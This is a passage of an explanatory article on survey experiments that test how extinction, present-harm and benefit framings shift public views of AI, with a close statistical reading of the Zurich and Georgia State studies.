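# How Framing Changes Public Views of AI Extinction Risk and AI Benefits: The Survey Experiments

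## How framing experiments on AI work and how to read their numbers

In a framing experiment on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers show different messages about AI to randomly chosen groups of people, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Some messages warn of human extinction, some discuss lost jobs or biased software, and others describe gains in medicine or daily life. University researchers run these studies to learn how firm public opinion on AI is, while pollsters and campaigners often want to know which wording persuades people. The subject gained prominence after the end of 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and newspapers began covering experts' disagreements over AI's dangers.

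### Extinction, present harm and benefit

An extinction narrative is a message that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The best-known short version is a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 with the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

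The sentence gives no date, probability or policy, and it doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. Its drafters kept it short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. But the sentence still combines a claim about extinction with a comparison to nuclear war, and it usually appears with the names of its famous signatories. If respondents in an experiment grow more worried after reading all this, any of the three could be the reason.

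Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, define existential risk narratives as those in which AI systems advance, escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They contrast these with the "immediate risks" narrative. A broader term is "present-harm narrative", which means a message about harms that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography or job loss.

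Some writers treat AI's immediate harms and extinction risk as competing concerns. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, ranks the displacement of workers as a documented and immediate risk, and argues that talk of extinction is an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated power. Others raise both concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the same press release that carried the extinction sentence.

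A benefit narrative stresses what AI could do for health, work, science or daily life.

### Framing, wording, order and messenger

All three narratives use emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations about a subject over others so that they weigh more in the audience's judgment. In a standard example from Druckman (2001), people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both descriptions are accurate, but they involve different facts.

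Equivalency framing keeps the facts fixed and changes only the words. In Druckman's example, people choose between policies against a disease, and their preferences can shift depending on whether the policies are described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In an AI version, researchers would tell one group that experts put the chance of human extinction at 5 percent, and another group that the same experts put the chance of survival at 95 percent.

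The distinction affects what we can conclude about respondents from a result. Someone who answers differently to "5 percent extinction" and "95 percent survival" has been inconsistent, since the two are the same forecast. But a respondent who becomes warier of AI after reading about loss of control may be reacting to a relevant point they hadn't considered before. Critics sometimes cite framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent, and that claim is much easier to support with equivalency frames.

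Three other effects can look like framing or mix with it.

A question-wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a survey question or its answer options are phrased. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Asking instead how soon, how likely or how worrying the threat is could produce a quite different percentage.

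An order effect is a difference in answers caused by which message or question came first. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) recounts the classic example, from the Cold War. Pollsters asked half of a sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37 percent agreed. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 percent then agreed to admit the communist reporters. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) studied the narrower response-order effect, in which the order of the answer options within a single question changes the result.

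A messenger effect occurs when the stated source of a message changes how people respond to it. To isolate one, researchers have to keep the text the same and vary only the source, for instance by attributing it to a computer scientist for one group and a company head for another.

### Why a message changes the answer

The ordinary picture of a poll is that people hold an opinion and report it. Zaller and Feldman proposed that on most issues people hold no opinion as specific as the question. What they have is a stock of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and these often conflict. Their model rests on three assumptions:

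1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which ones are salient is partly a matter of chance, but recently used thoughts have better odds.

A person might like the idea of AI finding new drugs and dislike the idea of machines nobody can switch off. Asked about AI without any framing, they might give either a favourable or a worried answer. Reading a paragraph about loss of control just before the question makes them more likely to think of those machines, which shifts their answer towards worry. Their ideas about AI may be the same as before, which is one reason to suspect that some framing effects fade.

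Zaller and Feldman tested the model on American interviews from 1987 about jobs, public services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers asked some respondents what had gone through their minds as they answered, and asked others to talk through the issue before answering. Between 36 and 48 percent of the first group showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75 percent of the second group. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

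The thoughts people voiced also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when they spoke after answering and 0.4 when they spoke before. Zaller and Feldman concede that this does not prove the thoughts caused the answers. People might choose an answer and then look for reasons to support it, which would also fit the higher correlation for thoughts voiced afterwards.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman later separated several steps that a frame can act on. To affect a person's opinion, a consideration must be available (the person knows and understands it), accessible (it comes to mind) and applicable (the person finds it relevant to the question). Availability matters for AI because many respondents have probably never thought about how software could escape control, so an extinction message may give them new information as well as change the emphasis. Most experiments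 cannot separate these two effects.

Zaller's model also doesn't cover everyone. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often just recall a judgment they formed earlier, so what is on their minds at the moment matters less. Zaller later listed kinds of opinion that the model leaves out, including those of "issue publics", the minorities who care a great deal about one subject and are harder to sway. The model should therefore work best where views are new and loosely held. That seems to be true of much of the public's views on AI extinction, though less so with each year of news coverage.

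### A between-subjects experiment, step by step

In a between-subjects experiment each person sees one version of the material, and the comparison runs between groups of people. It goes as follows.

Researchers recruit a sample, usually from an online panel, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent to a group. With enough people, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, interest in science fiction and every other trait, including those nobody measured. So if their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the likely reason is the material each group saw.

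In a framing experiment, the treatment group reads a message and the control group reads nothing or something neutral. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, each treated person saw five news headlines with their opening text, all on one theme, while the control group saw none. If the control group reads nothing, a difference between the groups could come from the particular message or from having just spent a minute thinking about AI. Giving the control group a neutral article about AI would separate these two effects. Comparing two treatment groups with each other also helps, because both have just read about AI.

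Everyone then answers the same outcome questions, such as "How worried are you about AI?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average, and the difference is the estimated effect.

The same average effect can come from different patterns of individual change. A rise of 0.25 points could mean that a quarter of respondents moved up one point and the rest didn't change, or that half moved up one point and a quarter moved down one. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because no respondent answers both with and without the message.

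Some researchers also measure people's views before the treatment. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents first rated AI on seven-point scales, including whether it is an opportunity or a risk and whether it requires regulation. Researchers can use such answers to adjust for differences in people's initial views, which makes the estimate more precise, and to check whether people who were already worried react differently. The drawback, which follows from Zaller and Feldman's third assumption, is that a question about risk makes everyone think about risk, including the control group.

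Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the country. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 14 claimed a representative sample but did not use the word consistently. A well-run experiment on volunteers can still give a sound estimate of a message's effect on those volunteers.

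### What other designs can show

A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same question twice, with a message or an event in between. Without a control group, it is weak evidence of the message's effect. Zaller and Feldman give an example from 1980, when interviewers asked Americans in January and again in June how hard the country should try to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and some 30 percent could have done so by chance. Yet the share favouring cooperation hardly moved, from about 41 to about 43 percent. If a campaigner had shown these people a film in the spring, he could have claimed to have converted hundreds who would have switched anyway. When the average does move, news in the intervening months could be the cause. A control group interviewed on the same dates deals with both problems.

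In a message-ranking exercise, respondents read several messages and pick the most convincing, or rate each one. This is cheap and covers many messages quickly, so campaigns use it to narrow down a list. The ranking shows which messages people say persuade them, but it doesn't measure whether the top message would change anyone's views. People may well give the highest ratings to messages they already agreed with.

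A focus group is a guided discussion among a handful of people. It yields no usable percentages, but a moderator can hear how people reason and which words they misunderstand. Long one-to-one interviews can also show what tick-box questions miss. Zaller and Feldman draw on interviews about equality that the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild held with 28 Americans. Her subjects answered fixed questions readily, but when she let them talk, they would "shade, modulate, deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration". Researchers can use such material to write better messages and questions, but they then need an experiment to measure the effects.

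### The size of an effect

A shift of 0.25 means little without knowing the scale and how widely the answers spread. The standardised effect, or Cohen's *d*, accounts for both. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their typical distance from the average. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that this lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

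Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. The control group's average worry is 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, the treatment group's is 3.25, and the standard deviation in each group is 1. The standardised effect is

*d* = (3.25 − 3.00) / 1 = 0.25.

Now draw one person at random from each group. If answers follow a bell curve, the gap between the two people has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the treated person scores higher is then

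Φ(0.25 / √2) ≈ Φ(0.18) ≈ 0.57,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. So the treated person comes out as the more worried of the two about 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent if the message did nothing. The two groups' answers would overlap by about 90 percent. For an effect twice as large, *Investigative Interviewing Research* gives a chance of 63.8 percent and an overlap of about 80 percent.

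The 57 percent is approximate. On a real five-point question, perhaps a quarter of such pairs would tie, and the figure counts each tie as half a win. In simulations, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026, *Not normal*) found that this probability becomes unreliable when answers are lopsided or one group's answers spread more widely than the other's, while Cohen's *d* was less affected.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens calls these cut-offs arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 would matter greatly if it were a reliable fall in suicides. Comparison with similar studies is a better guide. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people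 saw competing frames. An AI message that shifts worry by 0.25 is therefore not unusual, and it would be rash to infer that the shift will lead people to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

### Chance, and how researchers guard against it

Any two groups will differ a little by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed so that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval in the example above would run from about 0.16 to 0.34. A narrower interval means a more precise estimate, and an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect. Readers often overstate how certain they can be that a given interval contains the true effect, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence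 intervals*.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A large p-value does not show that the message had no effect. In *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) give a claim of "no effect" based on p = 0.16 as an example of bad reporting. They recommend deciding in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything bigger.

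The 0.05 rule becomes unreliable when researchers run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across three studies, so three or four would be expected to pass by luck even if none of the effects were real. Adjusted p-values are raised to account for the number of tests. The change can be large, and one of their results went from 0.02 to 0.22. When a paper reports both, the adjusted figure is the one to use.

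Adjustment only works if readers know how many tests researchers ran, which preregistration helps to show. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, and afterwards report every analysis they planned. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* says the purpose is to keep the results from influencing the choice of analysis. However, *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 preregistered psychology papers whose authors often departed from their plans. A team that follows a faulty plan exactly will also get a faulty answer.

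## Extinction, present-harm and benefit headlines: the Zurich experiments

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of it in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in April 2025.

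### The case that extinction talk distracts

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors' main objection to the image of AI as an all-powerful machine was that it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", as quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024). They also objected that a narrow group of technology executives was dominating the debate, according to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Price replies that good regulation has to cover both kinds of risk, and that a danger this large deserves attention even if it is improbable.

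Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They say AI already causes harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. In their view, AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and regulators and the public should not believe them. Bender was still criticising the companies' warnings in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her remarks to the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

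Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that the topic could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers. Their reason was that people and institutions have finite attention and tend to take cues from each other about where to direct it.

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the popular versions of the argument as a set of premises. According to these premises, extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future systems. The conclusion is that if extinction talk does all this, it distracts from present harms. All four effects concern companies, investors or politicians, not the worries of ordinary people, so a survey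 experiment can test only the part of the hypothesis that is about the public.

Even among the public, extinction warnings could either lower or raise concern about present harms. Häggström (2024) describes both possibilities in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. If people have a fixed pool of attention for AI's effects on society, any attention extinction gains is taken from present harms. But the warnings may also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and if enough of the extra attention spills over, present harms gain too. The fixed-pool model predicts that people who read about extinction in an experiment will rate present harms lower than the control group does, while the spillover model predicts higher ratings.

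### Three studies in five months

Hoes and Gilardi recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice. They ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

Three groups each read five headlines, about existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style or political slant. A headline about the end of humanity is probably still more frightening than one about biased software. Five headlines in a row on one theme are also unlike an ordinary news page, though they contain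 far less text than the long one-sided articles in some other experiments.

Respondents then answered up to three kinds of question about possible outcomes of AI:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the impact would be if the outcome occurred.

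Study 1 used the capability question, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be. Its wording also joins "will cause" to "be capable of causing", and a person may think AI is capable of something it will never do. For Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately, on scales from 1 to 10. The answers left them unsure how far people distinguished capability, likelihood and impact, so in Study 3 they asked about all three, with capability on both scales.

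Study 3 also had respondents rate every statement about extinction, present harms and benefits, rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind as in the first two studies.

### What the extinction headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi report these effects of the extinction headlines, each measured against the control group:

| What respondents rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
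| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
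| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the effect was about the same in both studies that measured it, and both results hold after adjustment. On the ten-point scale, the evidence is weaker and the effect looks smaller. The rise of 0.31 is about 3 percent of that scale's range, compared with about 6 percent for the rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale.

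Six of the seven estimates for present harms are increases, but only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is significant at the 0.05 level after adjustment. That result favours spillover over distraction. The rise on the same question in Study 3 was smaller and not significant. The control group read nothing, so part of the rise could come from spending a minute reading bad news about AI of any kind.

The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2 is the only estimate that supports distraction. In the same study, the headlines seemed to raise the perceived likelihood of present harms. Perhaps respondents thought these harms were more likely but, compared with extinction, less serious.

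That fall's p-value of 0.051 is too close to 0.05 to justify dismissing it. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because the same question produced a small rise there. But the two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce so large a gap in only about one pair of studies in a hundred, so something else may have differed. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that half of the people in Study 2 were British and that everyone in Study 3, including the control group, worked through the full set of extinction statements. Those statements could have put extinction on the control group's minds and hidden part of the headlines' effect.

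In Study 3, respondents rated present harms higher than extinction for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, welcomes the study's main finding but disputes this conclusion. People can rate a risk as less likely without being less concerned about it, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The ten-year limit in the likelihood question also favours present harms, since many of them are already happening. And if respondents thought extinction would have roughly the same impact as misinformation or lost jobs, they may not have read the impact question as being about the scale of the harm.

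### Benefit headlines, petitions and policy support

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, and the article gives numerical effects for four, all for the extinction headlines. For the benefit headlines, it has only a chart of each group's average ratings in Study 3. Respondents rated both benefits and present harms as more likely than existential harm and more within AI's capability. The article doesn't give the size of any change the benefit headlines caused, so campaigners can't use it to tell whether good news about AI calms people's fears.

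Two outcomes concerned a petition for responsible AI development, one for supporting it and one for signing it. Signing a petition is closer to action than rating a risk. Study 2 added a measure of support for AI governance and policies. The article lists these outcomes but doesn't report their results, and Study 3 left them out, so any finding on policy support would come from Study 2 alone, which had 3,000 participants. Readers can calculate the missing effects from the data and code that the authors deposited in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. The published conclusion is about how people rate risks, so it is not evidence that extinction messages leave support for regulation unchanged.

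The article also lists a task in which respondents ranked outcomes by impact, but it doesn't report the results. They would have been useful because a ranking addresses the argument about finite attention more directly than separate ratings do, since respondents can rate every outcome higher but can rank only one first. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised capability ratings by 0.28 points for existential harm and 0.18 for present harms, so existential harm gained 0.10 points relative to present harms.

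A commenter on the LessWrong post asked about the reverse effect, whether concern about present harms makes people take extinction less seriously. The design could test this, since one group read only present-harm headlines before rating extinction, but the article doesn't give the estimate.

### Ruling distraction out

The title of the *PNAS* article states without qualification that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In the text, the authors say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was more cautious still in the press release, University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), saying only that people who debate distant dangers don't "automatically" become less alert to present ones. The data support these two qualified claims better than the title.

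To show that distraction is absent or too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance. If the limit is 0.5 points in either direction, they test whether they can reject both a fall of at least 0.5 points and a rise of at least 0.5 points. If they can, the true effect probably lies in between, and they can treat it as negligible. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes how researchers looked for such tools during psychology's replication crisis, when they wanted to publish informative null results about findings they suspected were false.

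For distraction only a fall matters, so one of the two tests is enough. The published figures allow a rough version for Study 3. The effect on perceived impact was 0.11, with p = 0.45. That p-value corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, which puts the standard error at 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146. The lower limit of a one-sided test at the 5 percent level is then

0.11 − 1.645 × 0.146 ≈ −0.13.

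Study 3 therefore rules out a fall of more than about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. By the same calculation, the limit is about 0.14 for likelihood and 0.07 for capability.

If attention is a fixed pool, present harms lose whatever extinction gains, so the size of that gain is one benchmark for judging whether those limits are tight enough. Extinction gained 0.31 points on the ten-point capability scale, and Study 3 rules out a loss of that size on all three measures. This is better evidence against distraction than a p-value of 0.45. But Hoes and Gilardi did not set that benchmark in advance, and preregistration is meant to prevent choosing one after seeing the results. Ratings also may not trade off point for point, even if attention does. Study 2 can't rule out a loss of 0.31 points, because its estimated fall was 0.42.

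A replication that fixed the limit in advance and reported rankings could do much to resolve the disagreement between the two studies, but no other team seems to have published one. The nearest equivalent is a 2023 experiment by Friedrich. According to Häggström, participants who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems, which again suggests spillover. Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, does not consider the evidence conclusive.

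### Sixty-nine hypotheses

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 18 hypotheses in Study 1, 27 in Study 2 and 24 in Study 3. If no headline had any effect on any answer, the expected number of false positives at the 5 percent level would be

69 × 0.05 = 3.45.

If the 69 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97 percent. They aren't independent, because the same people answered several related questions, so false positives would tend to cluster. This makes the 97 percent figure unreliable but doesn't change the average of 3.45 false positives.

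The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With the 24 hypotheses of Study 3, a p-value of 0.02 would become 0.48. The adjusted figure in the article is 0.22, so the authors evidently used a milder method. The rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm is their safest finding under any method, since it appeared in two separate samples with a low adjusted p-value in each.

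Adjusting for multiple tests raises p-values, which makes it harder to claim an effect but easier to reach Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusion, that an effect is missing. Before adjustment, the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 would have counted as clear evidence of distraction on that measure. After adjustment, it narrowly missed the threshold, partly because the study also tested hypotheses on other subjects. There is no sign that Hoes and Gilardi added hypotheses to get this result, and they reported both sets of p-values. But a study built mainly to look for distraction would do better to name one or two primary tests in advance and keep them separate from the rest.

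### Public concern and institutional attention

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to the study in comments that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces. He admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. People can worry about biased software as much as ever while newspapers stop covering it and legislators turn to something else. Narayanan doubted that the coalitions were being distracted, too. He wrote that the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their general unwillingness to work together.

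Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar view from the legislative record. Biden's order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also find no evidence that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They are not neutral, since one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They concede some real trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might fund the removal of biased or toxic material from training data, which could do little to prevent extinction.

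These examples show that politicians kept working on present harms after the extinction warnings. They don't show whether politicians would have done more without the warnings, as the distraction hypothesis claims. The legislative record has no control group that could show this, and the experiments, which do have one, measure only opinion and not what legislatures do.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the question as contested. It cites the Zurich result as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Testing whether extinction warnings have this wider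 effect would require counts of articles, hearings and grants over several years, and a credible estimate of what those counts would have been without the warnings.

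## One-sided articles on AI's benefits and risks: the Georgia State experiment

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, of Georgia State University, gave Americans a full article about AI instead of the short headlines Hoes and Gilardi used. Some people read only about benefits and others only about risks. Taken at face value, the results, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, suggest that reading about AI's risks moves opinion two to three times as far as reading about its benefits. However, that ratio depends on the comparison with a control group, which is the weakest part of the study.

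### Two articles and a definition

The experiment ran in May 2024 on Forthright, an online panel, with a sample that matched US census figures. One group read a 426-word article on AI's benefits, and another read a 405-word article on its risks. The control group read only a definition of AI.

The risk article is mostly about everyday harms, so the experiment is weak evidence about how warnings of human extinction would change people's views.

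A second paper by the same team, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), describes a survey of 1,330 Americans from the same panel in the same month. Like the experiment's control group, which also had 1,330 people, they saw only a definition, so they are almost certainly the same respondents. They rated how much they supported developing AI further and whether future advances would be negative or positive for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The average of those last five ratings measured their beliefs about AI's impact.

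The effects, in points on scales from 1 to 7 and compared with the control group, were:

| Outcome | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI's impact will be positive | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | no fall | +0.21 |

The text of the journal article gives the same coefficients for two different outcomes. This is probably a copying error, although the two scales could have moved by identical amounts, so the tables are a safer source for the figures.

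### Removing the fast readers

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen removed everyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. The aim is reasonable, since finishing 405 words in that time would mean reading more than 800 words a minute, over three times the usual speed. But the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and removing people from only some of them can undo that. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that the resulting bias can be of any size and in any direction. They also reviewed 75 articles with experiments from three leading political science journals and found that about one in four had dropped people or split the sample based on something that happened after the treatment.

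A small invented example shows how this could matter here. Suppose each group has 100 people. Seventy are patient, and their support for AI averages 4.0. The other thirty are impatient people who like new technology, and they average 5.0. The control group keeps everyone, so its average is

0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 4.3.

Suppose the two articles are equally strong, and each moves its readers' support by 0.3 points. After the researchers remove the impatient people, the benefit group averages 4.3 and the risk group 3.7. The benefit article appears to do nothing, while the risk article appears to lower support by 0.6. If the impatient people liked AI less than the others, the bias would instead make the benefit article look stronger.

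How serious the problem is in the real data depends on how many people the researchers removed. The control group ended with 1,330 people and the two article groups with 829 and 877. Equal random assignment would almost never produce such a difference, so either the researchers planned a larger control group, or the 30-second rule shrank the article groups, or both. The researchers may have wanted a large control group that could double as a stand-alone survey, but *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* mentions no planned imbalance. If all three groups started with about 1,330 people, the rule removed 38 percent of one article group and 34 percent of the other.

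Could removal on that scale explain the whole asymmetry? On the impact scale, it would have to pull both article groups down by 0.20 points, so that the true effects were +0.60 and −0.60. With 36 percent removed, the people who left would need to be more favourable to AI than those who stayed by

0.20 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56 points.

That gap is large but not absurd. Palm and colleagues found a gap of 0.53 points on this scale between people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT and people who hadn't, holding other traits constant. If the rule removed only 10 percent, the gap would have to be 2 points, which is hard to believe. Knowing how many people were originally assigned to each group would largely settle the question.

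The comparison between the two articles is safer because both groups faced the same rule, and the difference in their final sizes could easily be due to chance. The groups ended 1.20 points apart on AI's impact and 0.91 points apart on support for development. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one-sided articles move opinion, but weaker evidence on how much each article contributed.

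The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. This gives a sound estimate of the effect of showing people the article, though those who skip it will dilute the effect. Researchers can also test attention before showing the article, but Nakamura and Imai (2026) warn in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that such tests can influence later answers.

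They propose a statistical method that combines at least three imperfect checks to estimate the effect on people who paid attention. In a later version of the Ku Klux Klan rally experiment, this estimate was larger than the effect in either the full sample or the group that had passed the checks. Inattention can therefore hide a real effect, and dropping people who fail a check may not recover it. The 30-second rule is a single check and a lenient one, since someone who spent 35 seconds on the article stayed in the sample.

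### Why the risk article might do more

Even if the asymmetry is at least partly real, it could be specific to these two articles. They are similar in length but may not be equally persuasive. With only one article on each side, the experiment can't distinguish between bad news having a stronger effect in general and this risk article being better written. A study with ten benefit articles and ten risk articles could separate the two explanations.

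A more general explanation is that people weigh AI's drawbacks more heavily once a message has drawn attention to them. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,150 people in Germany a positive or negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. After a positive article, perceived risks and benefits contributed separately to how much people valued the robots. After a negative one, the benefits counted for less the more risk a person saw. If views of AI follow the same pattern, an article about risk both adds drawbacks and reduces the weight of benefits people already believed in. The study had no group without an article, though, so it can't show whether the positive article, the negative one or both changed people's views.

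People may also recall worries about AI more readily than hopes. In the control group, which read no article, almost 40 percent were extremely concerned about fake photos and audio being used to sway an election. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a risk article only has to bring such worries to mind to have an effect. But the same fact could support the opposite prediction, because people who are already worried have less room to become more worried.

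The regulation result probably has a simpler explanation, which is that people can want both AI and rules for it. An article about new medicines can make them like AI more without changing their reasons for wanting rules. In *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Delaware report on a national survey from March 2020, most Americans supported developing AI and a majority also favoured regulating it. The 2024 control group shows a similar pattern. Each extra point of agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI went with 0.22 points more concern but only 0.07 points less support for development.

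The benefits article did not measurably lower support for regulation, and that result is moderately informative. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on each article's effect would be about 0.14 points. The study would then probably have detected a fall as large as the risk article's rise of 0.21 points, but could easily have missed one of 0.05. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment did lower support for regulating AI.

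### One sentence in March 2020

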